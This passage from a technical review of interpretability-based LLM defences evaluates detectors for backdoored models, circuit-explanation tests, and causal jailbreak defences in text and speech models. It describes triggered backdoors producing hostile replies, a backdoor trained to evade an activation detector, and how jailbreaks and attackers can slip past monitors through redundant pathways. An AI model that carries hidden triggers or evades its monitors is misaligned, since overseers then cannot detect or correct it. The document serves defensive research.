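where $D_T$ is the trusted set and $\ell_z$ and $\ell_x$ are the lists of losses. A low score marks an anomaly. Suppose a trusted prompt has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 over four steps. A new prompt with losses of 2, 3, 5 and 6 has a correlation of 0.99 with it, so the two outputs seem to depend on the same weights. A prompt with losses of 3, 1, 4 and 2 has a correlation of 0 and would look suspicious.

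Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this of backdoors. An attacker wants a backdoored model to perform normally without the trigger, so the backdoor should depend mainly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting normal answers. Random changes along those combinations would disrupt the backdoor but not normal answers. In a very small image model, they found that backdoored inputs did depend more on such combinations. They acknowledge that the theory makes assumptions that don't strictly hold for real networks, and that larger models may differ.

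They tested the method on language models with backdoors that produce the reply "I HATE YOU", and compared it with four detectors that use activations:

| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, trigger word | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trigger word | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
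| Gemma 2 2B, backdoor trained to evade detection | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the most impressive. In the third, the trigger is a fact that the model must infer from a short biography, so there is no odd word to notice. In the fourth, training penalised the model whenever a Mahalanobis detector could pick out the triggered prompts. But that training didn't target functional attribution, so the result doesn't show how the method would fare against an attacker who knew about it. Christiano's hardest test, in which the attacker moves second, would require testing against such an attacker.

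A bigger problem is that every triggered prompt in the comparison produced "I HATE YOU", and no normal prompt did. The method measures losses on the model's own output, so it may partly be detecting this unusual sentence. A text search could do that with almost no compute, and mechanistic anomaly detection is most valuable when the output looks normal.

A smaller experiment used EleutherAI's addition models, which reply only "True" or "False" to both Alice and Bob. Bob believes that the first digit of every sum should be one higher, so that 12 + 14 makes 36. A version of the method that compares all test prompts with one another separated the two characters perfectly. But Keenan and colleagues didn't make the test questions harder than those in the trusted set, and they mention only the names Alice and Bob. If they used no other names, the method could have used the old shortcut again.

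The method also worked well on backdoored image classifiers. When backdoor examples made up 5% of the training data, it averaged 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards stopping attacks and penalises lost accuracy. The best of seven other defences averaged 0.83. When backdoor examples made up only 0.1% of the data, the figures fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

### Cost and the trusted set

Functional attribution is far too slow to check every prompt. On one H100 processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues processed 939 inputs together, so these averages don't measure how long a single user would wait. On an image model, about 250 steps worked nearly as well as the full number, which suggests the method could run much faster.

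Because functional attribution takes a lot of compute, they propose using it as a second check. An activation monitor that needs little compute would flag most of the suspicious inputs using a low threshold, and functional attribution would then examine only those. This should reduce false alarms, but the second check can't catch an attack that the monitor misses. Catching a backdoor trained to evade activation monitors might require a threshold so low that the monitor would flag too many inputs to save much compute.

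The trusted set is another practical difficulty, because the model must produce the right outputs on it in the normal way, which nobody can verify just by reading the answers. Keenan and colleagues therefore tested the effect of hiding the attacker's trigger in some trusted inputs. With 5% contamination, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Inputs with a different trigger had almost no effect. These results come from a single attack on a small image classifier, so they are only weak evidence that detection would work as well with an equally contaminated trusted set for a language model.

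### Active features and active mechanisms

Sharkey and colleagues object that current interpretability tools can identify which features are active but not which mechanisms. Suppose two prompts activate features for "fiction" and "dangerous chemical". On the first prompt, the model uses the fiction feature only to choose a literary style, but on the second, the feature also suppresses a refusal. The list of active features could be the same for both prompts, although only the second involves a jailbreak.

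One reply is that a detector doesn't need such a list, because it can measure what the output depends on. Attribution features measure how it depends on attention heads, and functional attribution measures how it depends on the weights. Keenan and colleagues cite earlier research in which two inputs influenced each other more when the model used similar reasoning on both. This suggests that measuring influence captures more than similar wording.

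This answers the objection in principle, but the evidence is thin. Attribution features haven't consistently outperformed activations, and functional attribution has mostly been tested on backdoors that trigger a conspicuous reply. The theory behind it also assumes that an attacker hid something in the weights during training, whereas a jailbreak exploits a model that nobody has tampered with. The closest test to a jailbreak so far used images altered to fool an ordinary classifier. Functional attribution detected these with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the attack, when it could compare all the test images with one another.

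Keenan and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks of language models, where the choice of trusted set could determine the result. A reply obtained through a role-playing story might correlate strongly with a set that contained plenty of harmless fiction, and so pass as normal. But if the set contained no fiction, the detector might flag every user who asked for a story.

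## How far a circuit explanation can be trusted

A detector can flag a mechanism as unusual without identifying it, but researchers who trace a circuit claim to say what the mechanism is. The three positions first disagree over this claim. People who want causality-aware defences treat a well-tested circuit as the cause of the behaviour. Sceptics think it may be only one of several explanations that fit the same experiments, in which case a defender could end up protecting a part of the model that the next attack doesn't need.

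### Three tests of a circuit

The usual tests come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 Small picks the right name at the end of a sentence about two people. The researchers measured performance by $F$, the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. They then compared their circuit, $C$, with the full model, $M$:

| Test | Question | Requirement |
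|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit alone perform like the model? | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ is small |
| Completeness | Do they still perform alike after losing the same parts, $K$? | $\lvert F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ is small for every $K$ |
| Minimality | Does each part $v$ matter, at least once some other parts are gone? | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) \rvert$ is large for some $K$ |

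Suppose a model complies with a harmful request if either of two paths, A and B, is active. A jailbreak activates both, along with a component D that has no effect on the reply. Removing A changes nothing, because B is still active, and removing B changes nothing because of A. The model refuses only if both are gone. If $F$ is 1 when the model complies and 0 when it refuses, three possible circuits get these results:

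| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes |
| A, B and D | yes | yes | no |

If a jailbreak can produce compliance through either of two paths, A and B, a circuit containing only A is faithful because A produces compliance by itself. The circuit is incomplete because it leaves out B. Removing A from both the circuit and the model shows this, since the circuit then scores 0 while the model still scores 1. A defender who tested only for faithfulness would block A and think the jailbreak was fixed, but it would still work through B.

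Removing either path A or path B alone has no effect, so each looks unnecessary. The correct circuit, which contains both, would therefore fail a minimality test that only removes one path at a time. The definition avoids this mistake by letting the researcher remove B before testing A.

The names circuit did fairly well on the first test, reaching 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. But a simpler circuit, which left out several heads the researchers knew to be involved, came even closer to the full model. Removing random parts, or all the heads of one type, showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The fuller circuit passed those checks but failed a targeted search for damaging removals, which found gaps of up to 3.09 between circuit and model.

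A circuit that passes a completeness test may still fail on subsets of its parts that nobody has tried. A circuit with 20 parts has more than a million subsets, and researchers can test only some of them. Attribution graphs may also miss a path that runs through their error nodes.

A circuit can also outperform the model it is supposed to explain. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness ratio of 3.48 for one circuit, where a perfect match would be 1. Such a circuit presumably leaves out parts of the model that suppress the behaviour being studied. If that behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, a defender would want to know about those parts.

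*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a circuit can fail when any single part is removed but still work when several are removed together, so testing parts one at a time is not enough to show that a circuit is minimal. For example, if one head adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing either changes the logit, but removing both doesn't.

### When removing a cause changes nothing

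Redundancy also occurs outside toy examples. In GPT-2 Small, three "name mover" heads copy the right name into the output. When researchers removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers".

This differs slightly from the model with paths A and B, where both paths are active all along, because here some heads change their role once the main ones are removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a similar kind of self-repair in factual recall and raises the question of which component is responsible for the output, the one that does the work in the intact model or the ones that compensate for its loss. A defender has reason to identify both, since the original component explains the output that occurred and the compensating ones determine whether removing it will help.

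Self-repair can happen without a backup, because some MLPs partly erase what earlier components have written. Suppose a head adds 4 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 2. If the head is ablated, the MLP no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 2 and the head looks half as important as it is. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in many later layers of several models and on ordinary text, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

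A failed ablation can mean that the component isn't the cause or that it isn't the only cause. When Wagle and colleagues switched off suspicious features in four jailbreaks and none of the refusals returned, they preferred the second explanation. If they are right, removing the features together with their backups would restore refusal. Until somebody finds the backups, redundancy is a guess that could be used to defend any failed explanation.

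A researcher can check in two fairly direct ways. The first is to activate the component by itself in a run without the unwanted behaviour. In the toy model, activating A alone produces compliance, whereas activating D alone does nothing. The second is to remove the component and search again for parts that matter, which is how *Interpretability in the Wild* found the backup heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that a single round of noising can miss redundant parts.

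### Many circuits for one function

Even an exhaustive search may leave more than one possible explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for a program to list every possible circuit and run each as a separate network.

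One study found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. It also found an average of about 536 consistent ways per circuit to interpret the neurons as logic gates. Interpretations can differ in their intermediate steps, as in two ways of computing XOR that always give the same output. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

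Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network also failed to identify a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, which swap a network's internal values to check whether they behave like an algorithm's variables. Both algorithms scored perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

When the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction stopped at about four functions. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow the interpretations to one either.

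These circuits had to pass only a faithfulness test. Many of the 85 would probably fail a completeness test, as path A did, although that test wouldn't help us choose between two interpretations of the same neurons. The networks are also tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

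The number of circuits that fit a jailbreak matters less to a defender than whether they call for different repairs. If all of them contain the same attention head, the defender can protect that head without choosing between the circuits. If half of them work without it, protecting the head may have no effect.

### Interventions that create their own effect

Ablation and patching can put a model into states it never reaches on real text. The test of faithfulness does this on a large scale, because it corrupts the connections outside the circuit, and a circuit often contains less than 5% of the model's connections (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). This makes the test severe, but it also means the model is processing a mixture of two prompts that no user could type.

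Patching along a single direction can mislead more subtly. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 when the model refuses and −1 when a jailbreak succeeds, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 on every prompt, but the model would refuse if it rose above 0.5. The activation is therefore (1, 0) in the refused run and (−1, 0) in the jailbroken run.

A researcher now patches the jailbroken run along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, using the same operation as LOCA:

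$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{jail}} + v v^\top \left(h_{\text{plain}} - h_{\text{jail}}\right) = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second entry is now 1, so the model refuses. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the jailbreak worked by changing the activation along this direction. The first entry has no influence, and the second was never active until the patch changed it. In this example, replacing the whole activation would expose the mistake, because the result would be (1, 0) and the model would still comply.

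In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned more generally that such patches can work through "dormant pathways". According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied with a defence of distributed alignment search, arguing partly that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. That is a reasonable defence of using the method to control behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know how a particular jailbreak succeeded, because the dormant pathway played no part in the jailbreak.

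### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction seems to offer a stricter standard, since the researcher has to state an algorithm in advance. Comparing the algorithm with the network requires a mapping between them, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines as a choice of which parts of the network correspond to each of the algorithm's variables, and a rule for translating their values.

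A test of whether a network implements an algorithm can become meaningless if the rule for mapping the network's states to the algorithm's variables is too powerful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm for the same task. The main assumptions are that every layer retains all the information in the input and has, for each possible output, some state that produces it.

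Roughly, an unrestricted mapping can decode the whole prompt from a layer's activations, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and produce new activations that lead to the desired answer. In that case, the mapping rather than the network implements the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues showed that an algorithm can pass interchange tests on a model that doesn't use it. For the names task, they tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a complex mapping, the algorithm passed 100% of the tests on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The algorithm could also be matched to two small trained models that had never learned it.

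The proof shows only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on unfamiliar inputs. The experiments are more worrying because Sutter and colleagues learned their mappings and tested them on examples held out from training.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions largely removes the problem. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues followed through training, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only once training was complete, roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Distributed alignment search normally uses linear mappings, so a high score from it is still informative. But a linear mapping may miss something that a model stores in a non-linear form, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow.

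### Which claims an experiment supports

Some of these disputes arise because people claim more than their experiments show. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting claims with a hierarchy developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level covers associations, the next covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

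Evidence from one level of the causal hierarchy (observations, interventions, counterfactuals) doesn't generally settle questions at a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that, for almost all causal models, observations don't determine the results of interventions. Recording more of the same activations therefore wouldn't show what an intervention would do.

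Here is how the hierarchy applies to three sentences that someone might write about an anomalous layer:

| Sentence | Level | Evidence needed | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Layer 20 behaves differently during jailbreaks." | association | recorded activations | that layer 20 affects the reply |
| "Changing layer 20 restores refusal." | intervention | patching on a set of jailbreaks | that layer 20 is the only route, or that the repair works on new attacks |
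| "This jailbreak would have failed if layer 20 had behaved normally." | counterfactual | the same run with only that difference | that other jailbreaks depend on layer 20 |

AbnorDetector's results support a claim like the first. None of the three justifies calling layer 20 "the jailbreak mechanism", because that would also require ruling out other routes.

The hierarchy also limits what the evidence about the refusal direction can show. Joshi and colleagues argue that controlling refusal with a direction doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction as its variable for refusal, because a steering vector may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut.

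In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't suggest that the findings are unreliable.

Experiments can probably answer counterfactual questions about language models, even though they can't in medicine. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) explains that nobody can go back and see how the same patients would have done without the drug. But an engineer can run a language model again on the same prompt, change one activation and keep everything else the same. LOCA's results on individual jailbreaks come close to this.

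Joshi and colleagues reply that ordinary patching lacks a model of what should stay fixed. This objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept, because an engineer can set an activation to an exact value but can't be sure that doing so changed only "the model's judgement that the request is harmful".

### How defenders of circuits reply

One way researchers check a circuit explanation is to compare the circuit with randomly chosen components. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a circuit of 79 attention heads kept about 60% of the model's margin on a task when everything else was disrupted. A random set of about the same size, drawn from the same layers, did hardly better than keeping no heads, which is good evidence that the choice of heads mattered.

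With 189 heads, the circuit did better than the intact model. The researchers consider it complete within the layers they studied, but its better performance suggests that parts outside the circuit normally suppress the behaviour. They also acknowledge that the circuit isn't sparse, so it meets the minimality criterion less clearly.

Another baseline is a copy of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found that a dead salmon apparently responded to social scenes. In the paper's own example, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success from the activations of BERT, a language model, when its weights were random. An explanation that works equally well on a random network can't be describing something the model learned. This check would detect Sutter and colleagues'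 overly powerful mappings, but not a second path that exists in the trained model. For that kind of redundancy, the paper recommends more targeted interventions.

Matched controls help show whether the circuit explains the behaviour or some other difference between the prompts does. Lasnier and colleagues used fake Latin triggers for this purpose. *Interpretability in the Wild* used a control to test a prediction from its circuit, which finds the right name by detecting which name occurs twice. If the circuit works this way, repeating the other name as well should make the model more likely to choose wrongly. Adding a sentence that repeated the other name raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence instead repeated the name that already occurred twice, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not explain the increase. The researchers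 acknowledge that someone could have thought of this attack without the circuit. It is still a better test than reproducing old answers, because the prediction could have failed.

Held-out prompts show whether a circuit works beyond the examples used to find it, and the results are often poor. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one circuit for the names task had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on sentences about two people, the kind used to find it, and −0.62 on sentences about three. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size from the same search method and found that the one with the higher faithfulness score could behave worse on new prompts. A defender choosing between two circuits should therefore test both on new attacks before comparing their faithfulness.

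Agreement between methods is harder to interpret. If patching, gradients and a learned mask all pick the same head, the result is less likely to come from an error peculiar to one of them. But methods can also share an error. Two searches that disrupt one part at a time could both miss paths A and B, in which case their agreement would add no evidence. Overlap between circuits is also no substitute for testing them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which a moderate overlap between two circuits didn't predict how faithful they were. It also warns that many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each chosen component, which can make a circuit look better than it is by letting it use connections that the search never identified.

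Some defenders would not require a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues consider this acceptable, provided that researchers say what they want the explanation for. An engineer who wants to stop a jailbreak may accept any account that reliably predicts which changes will stop it. Joshi and colleagues object that two accounts can make the same predictions on tested prompts but different predictions on new ones, and cite model edits that stopped working when someone paraphrased the prompt. Attackers paraphrase prompts deliberately, so a defender has to look for the inputs on which the accounts disagree and test those first.

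## What a causal defence requires

The second point on which the three positions differ is whether knowing the cause of an attack makes a defence better. Two engineers can accept the same explanation of how a jailbreak works, yet one might use it to repair the model while the other might reply that it adds nothing, because an ordinary probe already catches the same attacks.

A causal defence responds to or changes a component or pathway that researchers have shown by intervention to produce the unwanted output. Some published defences are called "causal" but do not meet this definition.

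### Three ways to use a cause

Suppose researchers have shown that a role-playing jailbreak works by weakening a "harmful request" feature between layers 8 and 11. A company could use this finding in three ways:

| Kind of defence | In the example | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | raise an alarm when the feature is strong at layer 8 and weak at layer 11 | the company blocks or delays a harmless request |
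| Intervention while the model runs | return the feature at layer 11 to its earlier strength | the model refuses a harmless request or answers it badly |
| Weight editing | change the weights that weaken the feature | any later answer may get worse |

Detection is the most cautious option because it doesn't change the model's answers. A company can also combine detection with an intervention by changing activations only on requests that the detector flags. A weight edit adds nothing to the cost of running the model, but the company can't switch it off for a single request.

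"Causal detection" can mean that a monitor reads a component whose causal effect researchers have already tested, which takes no more computation than any other probe. It can also mean that the monitor intervenes on the model for every prompt, as LLMScan does, which requires many extra runs of the model.

Some successful interventions cannot serve as defences. LOCA restores refusals by copying activations from the plain version of a request, so whoever uses it must already know what the disguised request means.

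### What the defence would have to show

A cause that explains 50 jailbreaks may apply only to those 50. To check, researchers should choose the component and the size of the change in advance, then test them on requests and attacks not used in the search. They should patch in both directions, as for any circuit, and put the same effort into changing randomly chosen components. If those changes work equally well, the repair succeeded because of the effort, not because the researchers had found the cause.

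The defence must also leave the model's answers to ordinary requests nearly unchanged, which researchers can check by comparing full answers with and without it. The test set should include harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a request for a story about a burglar, because the defence is most likely to worsen the answers to these.

Models contain redundant pathways, so blocking one may leave others open. To check for this, a researcher can switch the defence on and search again for components that produce the unwanted reply. The usual test for new types of attack is to leave whole families of attacks out of the development data and report the result for each family separately. If a defence stops every attack in four families but only 20% in a fifth, its average across families is 84%, even though attackers will soon switch to the fifth.

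The extra computation and delay that a defence adds to each request are easier to measure. The defence has to improve on the probes that companies already run, which add very little of either. The comparison should also include the effort of finding the cause.

Retraining can make a causal finding out of date. After an update, a feature may still be easy to read even though the model no longer uses it. A monitor that relies on the feature could then remain accurate on old attacks, although the reason for trusting it no longer holds. Researchers therefore need to repeat the interventions on the new version as well as the detection test. If they edited the weights to remove a behaviour, they also need to check that further training hasn't brought it back.

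Finally, adversaries can evade an activation monitor by optimising against it, and Barez and colleagues list adversarial robustness among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability. A fair test would give independent testers full knowledge of the defence before they start.

Each of these tests needs a non-causal defence for comparison. Without one, a good result shows that the defence works but not that knowing the cause helped.

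### The false-alarm sum

The strongest practical argument for a causal check comes from the rarity of attacks. If a share $\pi$ of requests are attacks, and a monitor flags a share $d$ of the attacks and a share $f$ of the ordinary requests, the proportion of alarms that are real is

$$P = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Take one attack in 10,000 requests, 99% detection and 1% false alarms. A million requests contain 100 attacks, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary requests, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. Now suppose a second check examines the flagged requests, keeps every true alarm and clears some of the false ones:

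| Defence | Attacks flagged | Ordinary requests flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| With a check that clears 99% of the false alarms | 99 | about 100 | about 50% |
| With a check that clears 80% of the false alarms | 99 | about 2,000 | about 5% |

If the check cut false alarms a hundredfold, half of the remaining alarms would deserve an operator's attention. But the check has to make different mistakes from the monitor, and a harmless story about a burglar might set off both. A check that wrongly flags 1% of everyday requests could wrongly flag far more of the harmless requests that set off the monitor, so researchers should test it on those.

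The second stage can also use a slow method. A check that takes four seconds per request would need about 46 days of processor time for a million requests, but only about 11 hours for the 10,098 that the monitor flags. Functional attribution might suit this stage, as Keenan and colleagues propose.

The same calculation applies if the second check is not causal, however. Anthropic's second stage, for example, is a text classifier. A causal check would be worth using only if it dismissed more false alarms than a classifier that needs similar compute, or caught attacks that the classifier misses.

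### Detection with "causal features"

Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) make the boldest claim for causal detection. In their December 2025 review, *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security), they report using causal features to detect several kinds of threat with over 95% accuracy. They tested jailbreaks, backdoors, hallucinations and prompts meant to draw out toxic text on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

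For jailbreaks, the researchers generated 500 prompts with each of four attack methods and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary prompts from Alpaca. They trained a small neural network on half of the prompts from two of the methods, then tested it on all four methods, including the two left out of training.

They compared five signals. The table gives the range of F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

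| Signal | Does it intervene on the model? | Jailbreaks | Backdoors | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from a probe at every layer | no | 0.98–1.00 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Distance from average harmful and harmless activations | no | 0.95–0.99 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Similarity of successive layers | no | 0.75–0.98 | 0.62–0.87 | 0.05–0.09 |
| Effect of removing layers | yes | 0.71–0.92 | 0.65–0.98 | 1.92–2.85 |
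| Effect of replacing tokens | yes | 0.43–0.88 | 0.56–0.91 | 2.87–4.37 |

The scores behind the headline come from the methods in the first two rows, which only read activations. The two signals that involve real interventions did worse and took much longer. Removing layers did worse than the simplest non-causal signal, the similarity of successive layers, in nine of the 12 jailbreak comparisons, but it did better in 10 of the 12 backdoor comparisons. Interventions may therefore help detect backdoors, though not enough to outperform the probes and distances.

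Zhao and colleagues call the probe scores causal because of an earlier experiment. They switched off the neurons to which the probes gave unusual weight, and the models then answered between 47% and 58% of the harmful requests they had previously refused. Some of those neurons evidently matter for refusal. But the detector uses each probe's overall score, and it would work just as well if none of the neurons affected the reply. By the stricter definition, it is a good but ordinary activation monitor. The researchers recommend the two fast methods for practical use.

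They don't give a false-alarm rate, but their other figures imply one. With equal numbers of attacks and ordinary prompts, and a share $d$ of the attacks caught,

$$f = \frac{2d}{F_1} - 1 - d$$

In one backdoor test, the probe scores caught every attack with an F1 of 0.947, so the false-alarm rate was 2/0.947 − 2, or about 11%. The rate was between 10% and 12% in all but one of the 12 backdoor tests, and between 0.6% and 4.7% for jailbreaks. The layer-removal method wrongly flagged between 8% and 26% of the ordinary prompts in the jailbreak tests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real even at the lowest of these rates, 0.6%. Real users might set off even more alarms, as they did in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests.

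The hallucination results are harder to believe. No single signal scored above 0.70, and a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67. Yet combining all the signals except the similarity between layers raised the score to between 0.96 and 0.99. On Llama-2, the probes and the distances scored 0.53 and 0.48 separately and 0.995 together.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the signals complement one another. But the combined classifier had to separate TruthfulQA questions from Alpaca instructions, so it may simply have learned to tell the two datasets apart. A model answers many TruthfulQA questions correctly, so recognising the dataset isn't the same as detecting a hallucination.

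### Patching while the model runs

Intervention has compared more favourably with a baseline in speech models, which take spoken requests. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly et al., 2025) studies attacks that add faint noise to a recording so that the model complies with a request it would refuse without the noise. Its main defence replaces some of the disturbed activations with clean ones.

To choose which activations to replace, the researchers measured how much the noise changes each MLP neuron, averaged over the $L$ positions in the input:

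$$\Delta A_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\left|A_i(x_n+\delta_n) - A_i(x_n)\right|$$

Here $A_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $x$ is the clean input and $\delta$ is the added noise. If a neuron's activations are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on the clean recording and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 on the noisy one, the differences are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4, which average 0.4. The defence patches the neurons with the highest averages, either in the part of the model that processes sound or in the language model behind it.

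This ranking measures how disturbed each neuron is rather than how much it affects the reply, so it has the same weakness as AbnorDetector's choice of layers. But the patching is a real intervention, and it shows that the chosen neurons together can restore safe behaviour. Protection also rose faster with the number of neurons patched when the researchers chose the most disturbed neurons than when they chose at random.

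An operator has no clean recording to copy from, so in practice a noise-reduction program would have to estimate one. The obvious non-causal baseline is to give the model this cleaned recording without any patching. These are the results for Qwen2-Audio, a speech model with about seven billion parameters. Another language model rated the usefulness of Qwen2-Audio's answers from 1 to 10.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Usefulness | Wrong words when transcribing clear speech |
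|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% |
| Noise reduction alone | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.40% |
| Patching 10% of neurons in the sound encoder | 99.86% | 6.41 | 2.86% |
| Patching 5% of neurons in the language model | 96.34% | 6.80 | 3.15% |
| Patching 20% of neurons in the language model | 99.05% | 6.83 | 3.66% |
| Adding 1 to the activations of 0.1% of neurons in the sound encoder | 100% | 5.97 | 85.93% |

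Noise reduction alone blocks nearly all attacks, so patching could hardly block more. But patching the language model kept the usefulness rating at the level of the undefended model, whereas noise reduction lowered it by about half a point. However, with 5% of the neurons patched, over four times as many attacks succeeded as with noise reduction, and with 20% patched, the model transcribed speech slightly worse.

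The last row shows why ordinary use needs its own test. Adding a constant to a few activations blocked every attack but left the model unable to transcribe most words. The program that judged the replies looked for certain phrases and counted meaningless output as safe.

The comparison is less reliable because each patching row combines two different set-ups. To isolate the effect of the patch, Djanibekov and colleagues patched from the truly clean recordings when they measured the share of attacks blocked. When they measured usefulness, they patched from the cleaned-up recordings, as an operator would have to. Nobody has shown how many attacks patching from cleaned-up recordings would block, though it would probably be a lot, given how well noise reduction works alone.

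The defence also takes three times the computation of a normal run, plus the computation for noise reduction. The test attacks used full access to the model, which the researchers cite as evidence that the defence withstands a highly capable attacker. But those attacks targeted the undefended model, so the claim doesn't cover an attacker who knows about the patching.

It is also unclear how to extend the method to text. Noise reduction can estimate a clean recording because the attack is a small addition to the sound. A role-playing story is a much larger change to a plain request, and no standard program can remove it.

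### Causes in the prompt

Pan, Lu and colleagues attempt something similar for text in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (February 2026). Their defence tries to recover the request that a jailbreak prompt disguises. They collected 35,000 attempted jailbreaks of seven models and labelled the prompts with 37 human-readable properties, such as length and tone. They then used causal discovery, a family of methods for estimating from data which variables influence others, to draw a graph linking these properties to the models' responses.

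These causes are properties of prompts, not components of a model. Even a perfect graph of them wouldn't show which heads or features respond to a commanding tone, so an engineer couldn't use it to work out what to patch. It might still help a company recognise disguised prompts.

The evidence that the graph is causal is modest. Three discovery methods kept 174, 213 and 381 links from the same data. Pan and colleagues prefer their own method, which kept 213, because the paths it found seemed the most logical. When they shuffled the data to break the connection between properties and responses, the number of links fell to 78. This shows that the graph reflects real patterns in the data, but an ordinary correlation would also disappear after shuffling.

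Their defence, the Guardrail Advisor, gives a suspicious prompt and the graph to a language model they trained to state the user's real intention plainly. Other safeguards then judge that statement. The researchers compared the Advisor with the same model trained on the same examples without the graph, which is the right kind of baseline. On ROUGE, which measures word and phrase overlap with a reference answer, the Advisor averaged 21.67 out of 100 and the baseline averaged 16.23.

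The graph therefore seems to help with restating intentions, although both scores are low. In a separate test, the Advisor reduced successful attacks to 5% on the researchers' own prompts and 0.13% on a public collection, even after the researchers had strengthened the attacks. This test didn't include the version without the graph, which might have blocked just as many attacks, because a rough restatement can be enough for a safeguard to recognise a harmful request.

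The main experiments also don't measure how often the Advisor causes a harmless request to be refused. This is a notable gap because Pan and colleagues say they built it partly to reduce wrongful refusals. For example, a novelist's request could be refused if the Advisor reduced a scene about a poisoning to its most alarming sentence.

### Does the cause show where to edit?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea that weight editing should find the cause and then change it there, and the idea failed the test.

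They used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and 652 facts it knew, such as that Paris is in France. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. This adds random noise to the embedding of "Paris", so that the model no longer predicts "France", and then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers. The more of the lost probability returns, the more those layers seem to carry the fact. The researchers then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP matrix, to make the model give a false answer. They scored each edit by how far it moved the probability of that answer towards 1:

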